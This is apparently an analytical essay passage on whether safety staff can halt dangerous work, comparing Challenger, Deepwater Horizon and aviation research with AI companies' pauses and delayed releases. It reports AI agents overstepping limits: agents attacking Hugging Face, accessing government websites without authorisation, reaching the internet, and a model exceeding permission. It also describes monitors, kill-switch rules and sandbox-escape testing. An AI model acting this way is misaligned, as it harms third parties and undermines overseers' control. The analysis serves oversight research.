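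NASA's managers had some reasonable objections. They told the commission that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Soot had escaped past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F, which made it harder to blame the cold alone. Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. These were good reasons to ask for more tests, but the uncertainty was not evidence that launching was safe.

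The commission's own criticism of the burden of proof concerned a different warning, about ice on the launch pad. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that the ice was harmless. The commission thought NASA seemed to be asking Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. The ice did not cause the accident. The commission also found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, and one of the company's vice presidents said he had never used the words "no-go". Hedging like this makes it easier for managers to interpret a warning as permission to proceed.

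AI testers would be in Boisjoly's position if they had to prove that a model would cause harm before a company would delay its release. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases would instead require developers to justify continuing a major training run. This would help testers whose evidence was worrying but incomplete, as long as the people judging the safety case were willing to reject it.

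### What stop-work authority might have changed

Challenger is the strongest case for stop-work authority. If Boisjoly or McDonald could have halted the countdown without their managers' agreement, NASA would probably have waited at least until the weather warmed up. How long it waited would still have depended on who could restart the countdown.

Boisjoly might not have used the power, though. He told the commission that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. He was harsher in a later essay, *Ethical Decisions*, calling the managers' private discussion an unethical way to reach the decision. Someone who has deferred to managers for a whole career may need more than a new rule to overrule them in front of a customer.

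On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew first needed someone to challenge their explanation of the test. Stop-work authority would have helped only if that person had been confident enough to use it. At Texas Tech, nobody with safety expertise knew that any work needed to be stopped.

### What investigators do not see

Accident investigators study cases that ended badly, so they cannot determine how often people stop dangerous work. The Deepwater Horizon reports do not show how many other crews misread a pressure test and avoided a blowout by luck, or how many halted the job and found a bad cement seal. University laboratories had no national system for tracking accidents and near misses when the Chemical Safety Board investigated Texas Tech. The board had gathered preliminary information on 120 laboratory incidents since 2001 but could not calculate a rate from them.

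Investigators also know the outcome when they review a crew's decisions. The National Academies found that the Macondo crew proceeded despite indications from repeated tests that the cement had failed. That finding is accurate, but the indications were harder to recognise for people who expected the test to succeed. The Chemical Safety Board used a computer simulation to calculate how much oil and gas had entered the well, while the crew had to work it out from their instruments as they moved fluids between several tanks.

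Hindsight affects witnesses too. Several NASA officials testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known more. That may be true, but after seven deaths they had a strong reason to say it. William Lucas, Marshall's director, admitted that he would have thought differently with "the advantage" of the testimony he had since heard. He knew before the launch that some people at Thiokol had initially recommended waiting, but he did not tell the officials responsible for the decision.

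The driller on the Deepwater Horizon was on the 20th day of a 21-day stint of 12-hour shifts, and workers had complained of exhaustion in the March survey. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board declined to say that fatigue caused the blowout, because it did not know how much the crew had slept. It was similarly cautious about whether a visit by company executives had distracted the crew during the test.

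These reports occasionally describe successful stops. NASA called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of high crosswinds, then launched in the cold less than a day later. Its managers were evidently willing to accept a delay, at least for a hazard they already recognised as a reason to wait. Nobody can know whether launching in the wind would have caused an accident.

The closest example of a stop that prevented harm comes from Texas Tech. About three years before the 2010 explosion, a student in the same research groups mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive. When the student mentioned this at a group meeting, a principal investigator immediately divided the explosive into smaller, less dangerous quantities. No safety officer was involved, and the powder might not have exploded anyway. The student who was injured in 2010 had seen the incident, but nobody reported it outside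 the research groups, and it entered the public record only because a later batch exploded.

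## Surveys and experiments on whether people stop unsafe work

Workers surveyed about how often they step in to stop something unsafe say they usually don't. Cockpit recordings from aircraft that crashed show that somebody had almost always spoken up before the crash. These results conflict less than they appear to, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

### What oil and gas workers say they do

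In 2010, the RAD Group, a training and consulting firm, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, from roustabouts, who do manual work on rigs, to chief operating officers. Two-thirds worked in oil and gas services. *Study: Employees intervene in only 2 of 5 observed unsafe acts* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011) reported that respondents saw an average of three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 1.2 of them, or about 39%. They intervened in 62% of the acts that they also documented under their company's safety observation programme.

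Respondents said that 79% of their interventions changed the other person's behaviour immediately and 48% changed it permanently. Together, these figures mean that workers immediately stopped about a third of the unsafe acts they saw.

Lack of permission does not explain the rest. In *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011), the same team reported that 97% of respondents said their company had a policy allowing them to stop unsafe work. This is good evidence that a written policy is not enough. The policies may still have led people to intervene more often, but the survey could not test this because too few respondents worked without one to make a useful comparison.

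About a quarter of respondents said they usually kept quiet because the other person would become defensive or angry, and about a fifth because speaking up would make no difference. The team concluded that employees avoid intervening because they are bad at it. For example, 82% of respondents thought other people usually act unsafely to save effort, but only 8% gave that as the usual reason for their own unsafe acts. A worker who assumes a colleague is lazy will probably get an angry reply when intervening.

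This explanation is plausible, but a firm that sells training has an interest in finding a need for it. The two reasons together also cover fewer than half of the respondents, and the team inferred that past bad experiences had made people quiet but did not measure this. Ron Ragain, the firm's executive director, later gave a longer list of causes at an industry conference. According to Drilling Contractor (2014), it included production pressure, deference to authority and the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when others are present. Training workers to phrase objections tactfully would do little to reduce production pressure.

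The 39% figure also relies on workers' own estimates of what they do in an average week, and it leaves out dangers they never noticed. It counts any direct intervention, which could be as minor as telling a colleague to put his goggles back on. Halting a drilling operation while a manager waits is much harder, so people may use full stop-work authority less often than the survey suggests, although a more serious danger gives them a better reason to use it.

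In a separate survey, reported in *Five Crucial Conversations That Drive Workplace Safety*, Grenny and Maxfield (2011) also found that when colleagues dismissed new safety rules, nearly three in four people either said nothing or did not voice their concerns candidly.

### Whether managers are the problem

Respondents to the RAD Group's survey did not name discouragement from supervisors as a main reason for staying silent. But unions in Australia asked offshore workers about pressure from management in early 2025, and Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* (2026) reports that 25% of 501 respondents said managers pressured workers not to raise health and safety issues, compared with 16% in a 2023 survey of Australian workers in general. The report's text describes this as "approximately 19% higher", which does not match its own figures. It also reports that 72% of the offshore respondents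 worried that raising such issues could harm their job security, compared with 42% of workers in general.

The results may differ partly because of who ran each survey. The RAD Group recruited respondents through participating companies, and some employees may have hesitated to criticise their supervisors even though the survey was anonymous. The unions recruited their own members and wanted the results to support their case for stronger offshore safety laws. Members chose whether to respond, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to do so. The general survey used a broadly representative panel, so the gap between the two groups of Australian workers may be smaller than it looks.

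Like the survey of the Deepwater Horizon's crew before the blowout, the Australian survey measured fear rather than stoppages, but it also covered health and safety representatives. Australian workers elect these representatives, who can direct others to cease work if the employer has not dealt with a danger. About 81% of the offshore respondents said their workplace had one. Among workers on fixed-term, casual or contractor terms, who have the most to lose by objecting themselves, 10% did not know whether their workplace had one, twice the share among permanent staff.

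### A plank that looked too weak

Surveys depend on respondents' memory and honesty, so psychologists at the London School of Economics designed experiments to watch people decide whether to object. In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) told participants they were joining a creativity study. Each participant thought of uses for a plank and some blocks of wood, then helped a research assistant test ideas that a previous participant had supposedly suggested. One idea was to lay the plank across two chairs as a bench or, in the last experiment, a footbridge.

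Written instructions gave the plank a maximum load well below the weight of most adults, though it could actually hold at least 125 kg. When somebody was about to sit or walk on it, the researchers recorded whether the participant questioned this. Even a mild remark, such as that the bench would suit a child but not an adult, counted as speaking up.

| Experiment | Participants who read the warning | Stated maximum load | What happened | Share who saw a danger | Share of those who stayed silent |
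|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62 | 45 kg | The participant or the assistant sat on the plank | 81% thought it would break | 58% |
| Second | 69 | 42 kg | The assistant sat on it | 42% said they were concerned | 57% |
| Third | 75 | 30 kg | The assistant walked across it | 68% said they were concerned | 49% |

About half of the worried participants let a stranger step onto a plank they thought might break, even though nobody in these experiments risked upsetting a boss or losing a job. The 49% figure is not an estimate of how often people stay silent at work, because the researchers adjusted the experiment until about half of the participants spoke. An even split makes it easier to test what encourages or discourages people from speaking. Most participants were also students with no knowledge of timber, and the second and third experiments included only 28 and 51 people who said they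 were concerned.

The researchers asked about concern only afterwards, so someone who had kept quiet might have preferred to say there had been nothing to worry about. That would make silence look rarer than it was.

The experiments are more useful for judging how reliable surveys are. In the second, 23% of participants misreported whether they had just raised a concern, and most of them claimed to have spoken up when they had not. In the third, 19% misreported, though the tendency to falsely claim to have spoken up was weaker. If rig workers make similar errors when recalling a whole week, their true rate of intervention could well be below 39%.

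Fear of social awkwardness seems to have kept some participants silent. Among worried participants in the third experiment, those who stayed silent were more concerned about looking like troublemakers or offending the assistant than those who spoke up. But in the second experiment, the researchers varied whether participants could expect a negative reaction to speaking up, and this made no significant difference. Either fear was partly an excusethat people gave afterwards, or the experiment was too small to detect its effect.

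### What cockpit recorders picked up

The same three researchers then studied real emergencies in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021). They collected transcripts of cockpit and radio conversations from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Their assistants went through 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers, marked each turn in which someone raised a hazard, and checked the next three turns to see how the others responded.

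Crews raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. In one of those two, Air India 182, a bomb destroyed the plane, so the crew may have had nothing to warn each other about. On average, about 14% of what crews said concerned a hazard. These findings are hard to reconcile with the common belief that planes crash because junior officers are too frightened to speak.

The paper is inconsistent about whether captains listened when crews spoke up. According to its discussion, others "often ignored or rejected" safety concerns, but according to its results, most responses were favourable. The coders found only effective listening in 82 accidents, repeated poor listening in 33, and a single bad response in three. These groups cover 118 of the 172 accidents, and poor listening occurred in fewer than a third of those 118. The detailed results deserve more weight than the discussion, so it would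 be wrong to say that crews usually speak up and captains usually ignore them.

The paper also reports that crews listened less to junior members than to senior ones, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce (p = 0.002). But the test statistic printed beside the p-value (F = 1.345, with 1 and 229 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The same problem affects the finding that listening improved after about 1981, when airlines began training crews in teamwork. Both claims are plausible but need checking before anyone relies on them.

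Many of the aircraft crashed even though a crew member spoke up and was heard. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew reacted too late and 24 people died. On SAS 751, the first officer reported engine trouble several times and the crew understood him, but ice had already got into the engines.

In other accidents, better listening might have helped. The flight engineer on Kalitta 808 warned twice that the aircraft was losing airspeed while the captain was looking for a strobe light near the runway. On TWA 514, the first officer complained that the altimeter reading was jumping around and that watching it "gives you a headache". The captain did not respond, perhaps because this sounded more like grumbling than a warning. In *The sounds of safety silence*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) use the term "muted voice" for cases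 where people withhold part of a concern. Researchers can easily miss muted voice if they classify every remark as either speech or silence.

The biggest weakness is that all 172 flights ended in accidents, so the study, like accident investigations, leaves out cases where an objection prevented one. Airlines restrict access to recordings of normal flights and near misses, so the researchers could not calculate how often speaking up prevents a crash. They also used only two transcripts to test whether two people would code the conversations the same way.

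Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, partly addressed the first problem by including near misses among 45 flight-deck transcripts. They distinguished listeners who act on a warning or try to make sense of it from those who dismiss it or only seem to engage. A captain who says "okay" and changes nothing would probably fall in the second group, though he might score highly on a questionnaire about whether he was open to concerns.

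### Why the surveys and recordings seem to disagree

The RAD Group counted unsafe acts, while the cockpit study counted accidents in which anybody spoke at least once. An accident may give a crew many chances to speak, so even a fairly quiet crew will probably take one. Suppose a crew has ten separate chances to raise a hazard and takes each with a probability of 39%, the rate in the oil and gas survey. The chance that it speaks at least once is 1 − 0.61¹⁰, or more than 99%. In the recordings, crews spoke in 170 of 172 accidents, also about 99%.

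Real chances to speak up are not independent, so this calculation only shows that the two results could both be true. But it does undermine a comparison in the cockpit paper. Noort and colleagues contrast their near-perfect rate, which is per accident, with an earlier estimate that people raise about 44% of their concerns, which is a rate per concern.

The recordings also omit what people decided not to say, so a first officer who mentioned the weather but kept quiet about the captain's approach speed would count as having spoken up. The cockpit study includes hazards that captains themselves raised, and captains need less courage than first officers to mention them. Pilots also have a stronger motive to speak than someone watching a colleague work without gloves, because the crash they are warning about could kill them.

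For these reasons, the recordings do not refute the surveys. People seem to stay silent about many hazards, speak up about some, and speak up more when their own lives are in obvious danger. AI testers are more like the colleague who notices that someone else isn't wearing gloves, since any harm is unlikely to happen to them.

### A power to stop or a right to be heard

If the main problem is that people don't speak up, giving them more power will help only if they are willing to use it. Nearly all the workers in the RAD Group's survey already had permission to stop work. A right to be heard would help them even less, because they would still have to speak up first.

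A hold point could prevent more unsafe work than relying on people to speak up. If the research assistant had needed the participant's signature before stepping onto the plank, the assistant would have stayed on the floor unless the participant signed. Some participants might have signed anyway, and the experiments did not test this. But refusing to sign a form is probably easier than interrupting a stranger, and being asked to sign gives a worried person a moment to think.

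The case for stop-work authority is stronger when people speak up but others don't listen. On Aeroflot 9981, the co-pilot called for the crew to abandon a dangerous landing, but the captain asked why and agreed too late. A rule that made any pilot's call to abandon a landing binding would have avoided that delay. On Kalitta 808, a right to be heard might have been enough for the flight engineer, because the captain seems to have missed the warnings rather than rejected them. Neither a binding call nor a right to be heard would have cleared the ice from SAS 751's engines.

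The Challenger engineers also spoke clearly before the launch, and their managers overruled them. An AI company that only encourages its testers to speak up would not prevent that kind of failure. Requiring executives to answer testers in writing would help if the executives were not paying attention. If they understood the warning and wanted to launch anyway, the testers would need the power to stop them.

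### Stops that nobody counts

Workers sometimes stop a job without anyone describing it as a safety decision. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months of fieldwork at a water company, including shifts with six maintenance crews. The crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to another crew with more suitable equipment or more time. The crews found stopping easy because they saw it as choosing the best way to get the job done.

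Safety procedures sometimes made the crews think about stopping but rarely made them do it. If one crew could not comply with a procedure, the next crew would probably have the same difficulty, so handing over the job seemed pointless. Havinga and colleagues conclude that companies can encourage crews to stop by giving them another way to complete the job, one they can arrange themselves.

This study was small and defined stopping broadly, including any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished at its assigned time. Still, it suggests that surveys about "stop-work authority" may miss many ordinary stops. It also helps explain why an AI release could be harder to stop than a pipe repair. A maintenance crew can pass a burst pipe to colleagues with a bigger excavator, but a tester who wants to delay a launch usually cannot offer executives another way to launch on the same day.

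Earlier focus groups by Weber and colleagues (2018), which Havinga and colleagues summarise, give more support to written policies. Weber and colleagues found that job security, credibility and fear of other people's reactions all affected whether workers stopped a job. Workers found a stop-work policy useful because they could cite it as their reason. A policy may therefore help people who already want to stop, even if it does not persuade others.

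### Safety officers and AI testers

Most of this research concerns people who share the work, rather than specialists who inspect or test it. Surveys of biosafety officers would be the closest comparison for AI safety staff, since both mostly advise. Chamberlain, Burnett and colleagues (2009), in *Biosafety Training and Incident-reporting Practices in the United States*, surveyed American biosafety professionals in 2008, but about training and incident reporting. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper, argued from conversations with biosafety professionals, compliance staff and researchers that biosafety professionals lack "the authority or structure needed to act decisively". Such conversations can identify a problem, but they cannot measure how often an officer wants to stop an experiment and can't.

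A biosafety officer who has persuaded a researcher to stop an experiment may report that she stopped work, even though she had no power to insist. A survey would therefore need to ask separately whether she was allowed to halt an experiment, whether she had ever tried, and whether the researcher could have refused.

The same questions would suit AI safety staff. Individual former employees' accounts can describe particular disputes, but not how common they are. Asking testers whether they feel free to raise concerns would produce results like the Australian unions', which are useful evidence of fear but don't show what happens to the work. It would be better to ask each tester about the last time they thought a training run or a release should wait, including whom they told, whether it waited, and who decided to resume. The researchers should then compare the answers with the company's own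 logs, since about a fifth of the people in the last two plank experiments could not accurately describe what they had just done.

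## Pauses and delayed releases that AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several pauses in training and delayed releases, most of them in 2026. Their accounts are fairly good evidence that work stopped, but they seldom name the person who stopped it. None describes safety staff halting work that executives wanted to continue. AI companies also don't publish logs showing who asked for a delay and who agreed to it.

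### An open model in July 2025

In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of an open model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch story, reported that OpenAI had planned to release it the following week. Altman said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again, and did not know how long this would take. He also pointed out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are out. A company can shut down an app that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't stop people from using an open model they have already downloaded.

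Altman announced the delay, so he presumably made or at least approved the decision. Safety may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had already postponed the model in June, when Altman hinted at an unexpected and impressive result rather than a danger. Aidan Clark, who led the open-model team, said in July that the company wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect, which could include its performance. Outsiders can't tell how long safety tests alone would have delayed the release.

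### What Zico Kolter told the court

The best evidence that anyone other than an executive has delayed a release is testimony from a trial. On 12 May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. Not For Private Gain, quoting the transcript, reports that he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed models. He said nobody pushed back.

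Kolter was speaking in court about his own committee's actions, so his account is stronger evidence than a company's blog post, but he also has an interest in showing that the committee does its job. As Not For Private Gain notes, the public doesn't know when or why the committee requested the delays. They may have come before or after October 2025, when the committee gained its contractual right to block releases. One of them could be the delay of the open model, although Altman's statement, as Liberal.gr quoted it, did not mention the committee.

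"Requested" is an odd word for a committee that can halt a release. It may be politeness, since people who can give orders often ask first. The company agreed both times, so the requests don't show what would have happened if it had refused.

The informal delays may reveal more about the committee's influence. If a release must wait for the committee's final review, and the review must wait for data, the committee can delay a launch by asking a difficult question, without first concluding that anything is wrong. A tester whose question reached the committee could therefore delay a launch without having to prove that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can't delay a launch this way, because leadership may decide without it.

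### The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI passed up at least two chances to end the evaluation of its AI agents' hacking abilities before the agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", despite suspicious activity by the agents. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within a week, the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

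The June decision differs from the decision to launch Challenger, in which managers overruled engineers who wanted to wait. OpenAI's responders looked at the activity and judged that the evaluation could continue. They only advised, so someone else may have made the final decision, but the responders didn't recommend stopping. Giving them stop-work authority would therefore probably have changed nothing.

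The words "was not required" suggest that the responders asked whether anything obliged them to stop. An offshore worker has to ask whether the activity could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm. That question is more likely to lead to a halt when nobody yet understands what the agents are doing. This may be reading too much into three words, but the difference between the two questions matters to anyone writing instructions for responders.

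Even less is known about the restart on 7 July, and it is unclear who approved it. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's fixes during this period as partial. An offshore restart would have required a written decision that the danger was gone. But staff may have seen the interruption as an ordinary repair, because a crashed server doesn't look dangerous. The Deepwater Horizon's crew likewise stopped their pumps without recognising the danger.

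Other people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem. As early as May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but did not understand the significance. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". These warnings are easier to recognise now that the outcome of the tests is known. The SSC can halt a release, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier incidents.

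### The August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that after the attack, the company immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

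On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and by 10 August it had halted some internal activities involving the model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted on his website.

The post of 18 August also disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it ran smaller ones. The post gives no dates for the two-week pause but describes it in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it only after it ended.

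In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers continued during the pause. She called it the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. This may be true of training, but the SSC had already delayed releases.

OpenAI's reason for pausing is unclear. The post mentions both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented the safeguards as part of a broader tightening of standards.

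The reason for a pause affects what safety staff can do next time. If OpenAI stopped because its Preparedness Framework requires a halt at the Critical threshold, a tester could cite that rule when another model reaches the threshold. If OpenAI stopped because leadership felt uneasy, another pause would depend on whether leadership felt uneasy again.

The post also doesn't identify who made the decision. It uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, who said that "we have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development". Both are senior research managers, so their involvement suggests that the people responsible for the training also supported the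 pause, but it doesn't show whether they proposed it.

OpenAI gave clearer conditions for restarting some work than for the rest. Many Astra workloads had to stay paused until they met a new security standard, and the company moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. That order makes sense, because halting all work on a model also halts research into whether it is safe. For the largest training run, OpenAI said only that it wanted more evidence of alignment, without saying how much would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August.

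OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff should halt a flagged run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In July, OpenAI had described a weaker arrangement for models working on long tasks. After a monitor paused a session, the user could decide to continue it, even though the user is the person most likely to want the task finished.

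OpenAI reported that all this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the company's estimate of the extra computing that the monitoring needs. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced something with less expense and delay, which is a reason to believe that the pause was real, though it doesn't show whose idea it was.

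### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's September pause followed the configuration error that let a research model reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October. Inference means running a model, so the pause must have covered at least some internal deployment as well as training. An 11-day pause ending on that date would have begun on about 20 September.

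The Associated Press (2026) reported during the pause that it came after OpenAI had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. In its later account, OpenAI mentions the configuration error instead. Both may have contributed, but not knowing which problem caused the pause makes it harder to judge whether the company had fixed it.

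OpenAI tested whether its safeguards were good enough to resume by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. It then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI chose this standard, ran the test, and judged the result itself. The standard is lower than finding no route at all, but it may be sensible, because no test can prove that a system has no weaknesses left.

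According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. This shows that outsiders may have only the company's word that a problem is fixed. The review was separate from the September pause, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI restarted too soon.

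OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on its earlier announcement could reasonably have thought training was still paused. Such a delay makes it hard for outsiders to object to a restart, since they may learn of it only when the work is well under way.

By November, according to The Insider, a Russian news site, OpenAI was also using Control Room, its central system for stopping research jobs.

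### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September, three days before training resumed, that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

The Associated Press attributed the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. Of the accounts of pauses and delays in 2026, this one comes closest to describing a company that stopped a release because staff raised a concern. But the report doesn't explain how the concerns led to the delay. The researchers may have recommended a delay, or they may only have reported test results that alarmed an executive. Altman may have agreed at once or after a week of argument.

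Jain's role in the announcement doesn't show who made the decision. Even if Altman did, OpenAI had good reason to let her explain it, since the public is more likely to believe a safety explanation from her.

"The bar" is also vague. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track the habit of exceeding permission as a danger in itself, so the company may have held back the model for a reason its published thresholds didn't cover. If so, safety concerns had more influence in this case than the written rules guaranteed. The SSC could have blocked the release on such grounds, but the Associated Press did not mention the committee.

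The Wall Street Journal first reported the delay, so it isn't clear whether or when OpenAI would otherwise have announced it. The news came a day before a White House meeting on AI and Altman's keynote at OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI might have welcomed a chance to show restraint before facing questions about safety, though it might equally have preferred to talk about a new model.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

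When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

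Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic would move pretraining from November to January, and would delay it further if, by its own assessment, it had not made satisfactory progress on safety by then.

In effect, Anthropic put a hold point before a training run. This is usually easier than halting a run midway, because nobody has to interrupt colleagues or discard part of an expensive computation. The delay applied only to pretraining the next model, and nothing in the reports indicates that Anthropic stopped using or selling its existing ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* begins by saying that Anthropic had delayed a model's release, but later correctly says that the company had delayed pretraining. The release may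 well come later as a result, but Anthropic was not holding back a finished model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's findings partly support him. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks might produce about as much progress as three months did previously. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

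Outsiders can't easily check how much time Anthropic lost to the delay, because only Anthropic knows when pretraining would otherwise have started. A company that was short of computer chips could announce the same delay and attribute it to caution. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but its announcement alone isn't enough to rule it out.

Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, so its executives now had shareholders to consider as well. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the Business Times described the rise as a rebound from the previous week's fall, and there were also reports that Anthropic was about to make an announcement on encryption. The one-day rise is therefore poor evidence that companies can delay training without upsetting investors.

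Anthropic also adopted what Amodei called an experimental waiting period. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant as a small step toward keeping AI systems from improving themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Of the measures Anthropic announced that day, only the 14-day wait will apply to one model after another. Like a hold point, it takes effect without anyone raising an alarm. But as Lotz describes it, the wait ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has approved the next step. If testers found something worrying on the thirteenth day, they would still need someone with authority to extend the wait. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier.

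Lotz lists paused model launches among Anthropic's voluntary measures, but gives no dates or reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop developing AI if it believed it could not do so safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would recognise such a situation and then stop. A promise to stop would be more convincing if Anthropic said what evidence would trigger it and who besides the chief executive could invoke it.

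### Who stopped what

The table sets out what is publicly known about each decision.

| Decision | Who decided | Stated ground | What stopped | For how long | Who allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open model, July 2025 | Altman announced it | More safety tests | A release | No date given | Not stated |
| Two delays before 12 May 2026 | The SSC requested them | Not public | Releases | Not public | Not public |
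| Hugging Face evaluation, 27 June 2026 | Responders advised against stopping | Stopping "was not required" | Nothing | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Cyber evaluations, 4 July 2026 | Not stated | A crashed server | Cyber evaluations | Up to three days | Not stated |
| OpenAI's August pause | Not stated | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Not stated |
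| OpenAI's September pause | Not stated | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training and at least some internal use of frontier models | 11 days | OpenAI, after its own tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not stated; the head of safety systems explained it | It "didn't quite meet the bar" | A release | No new date given | Not stated |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Amodei announced it | More time for security and alignment | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic, if it is satisfied with its progress |

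"Not stated" could cover very different arrangements. Suppose OpenAI announced that it had paused training. Leadership might have done so within hours because a tester found a serious problem and asked for a pause, or the chief scientist might have ordered it and the testers learned of it by email. Safety staff would have a great deal of influence without formal authority in the first case, but might have no influence in the second.

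These announcements also can't show how often leadership rejects a request to stop, because there is no pause to announce when a tester asks for a delay and the launch goes ahead. The decision of 27 June became public only after the agents had attacked another company and OpenAI had investigated, just as the public learned what happened on the Deepwater Horizon because the disaster was investigated.

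There may also be more successful stops than outsiders know about. The SSC's two requests became public through a lawsuit, and a newspaper first reported the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company may keep quiet about a delay because it never announced the original date, or because it doesn't want to reveal a weakness to rivals. The known cases could therefore make these companies look more or less cautious than they are. Amodei himself writes, in a passage thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

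OpenAI could fill some of these gaps without revealing much about its technology. The agreements that allowed its restructuring require it to report every year on its progress toward its mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked it to use the first report to disclose when and how the SSC had delayed releases, and how the company had kept the committee informed of incidents before the Hugging Face attack. To show how much influence its own safety staff have, OpenAI would also need to report how often the SAG advised it to wait and how often leadership went ahead anyway.

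## Reports of shortened testing and skipped reviews before release

People who tested OpenAI's models told newspapers in 2024 and 2025 that they had a week or less for work that had once taken months. According to 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed it. OpenAI's former chief technology officer also testified that Sam Altman had given her a false reason for skipping a review.

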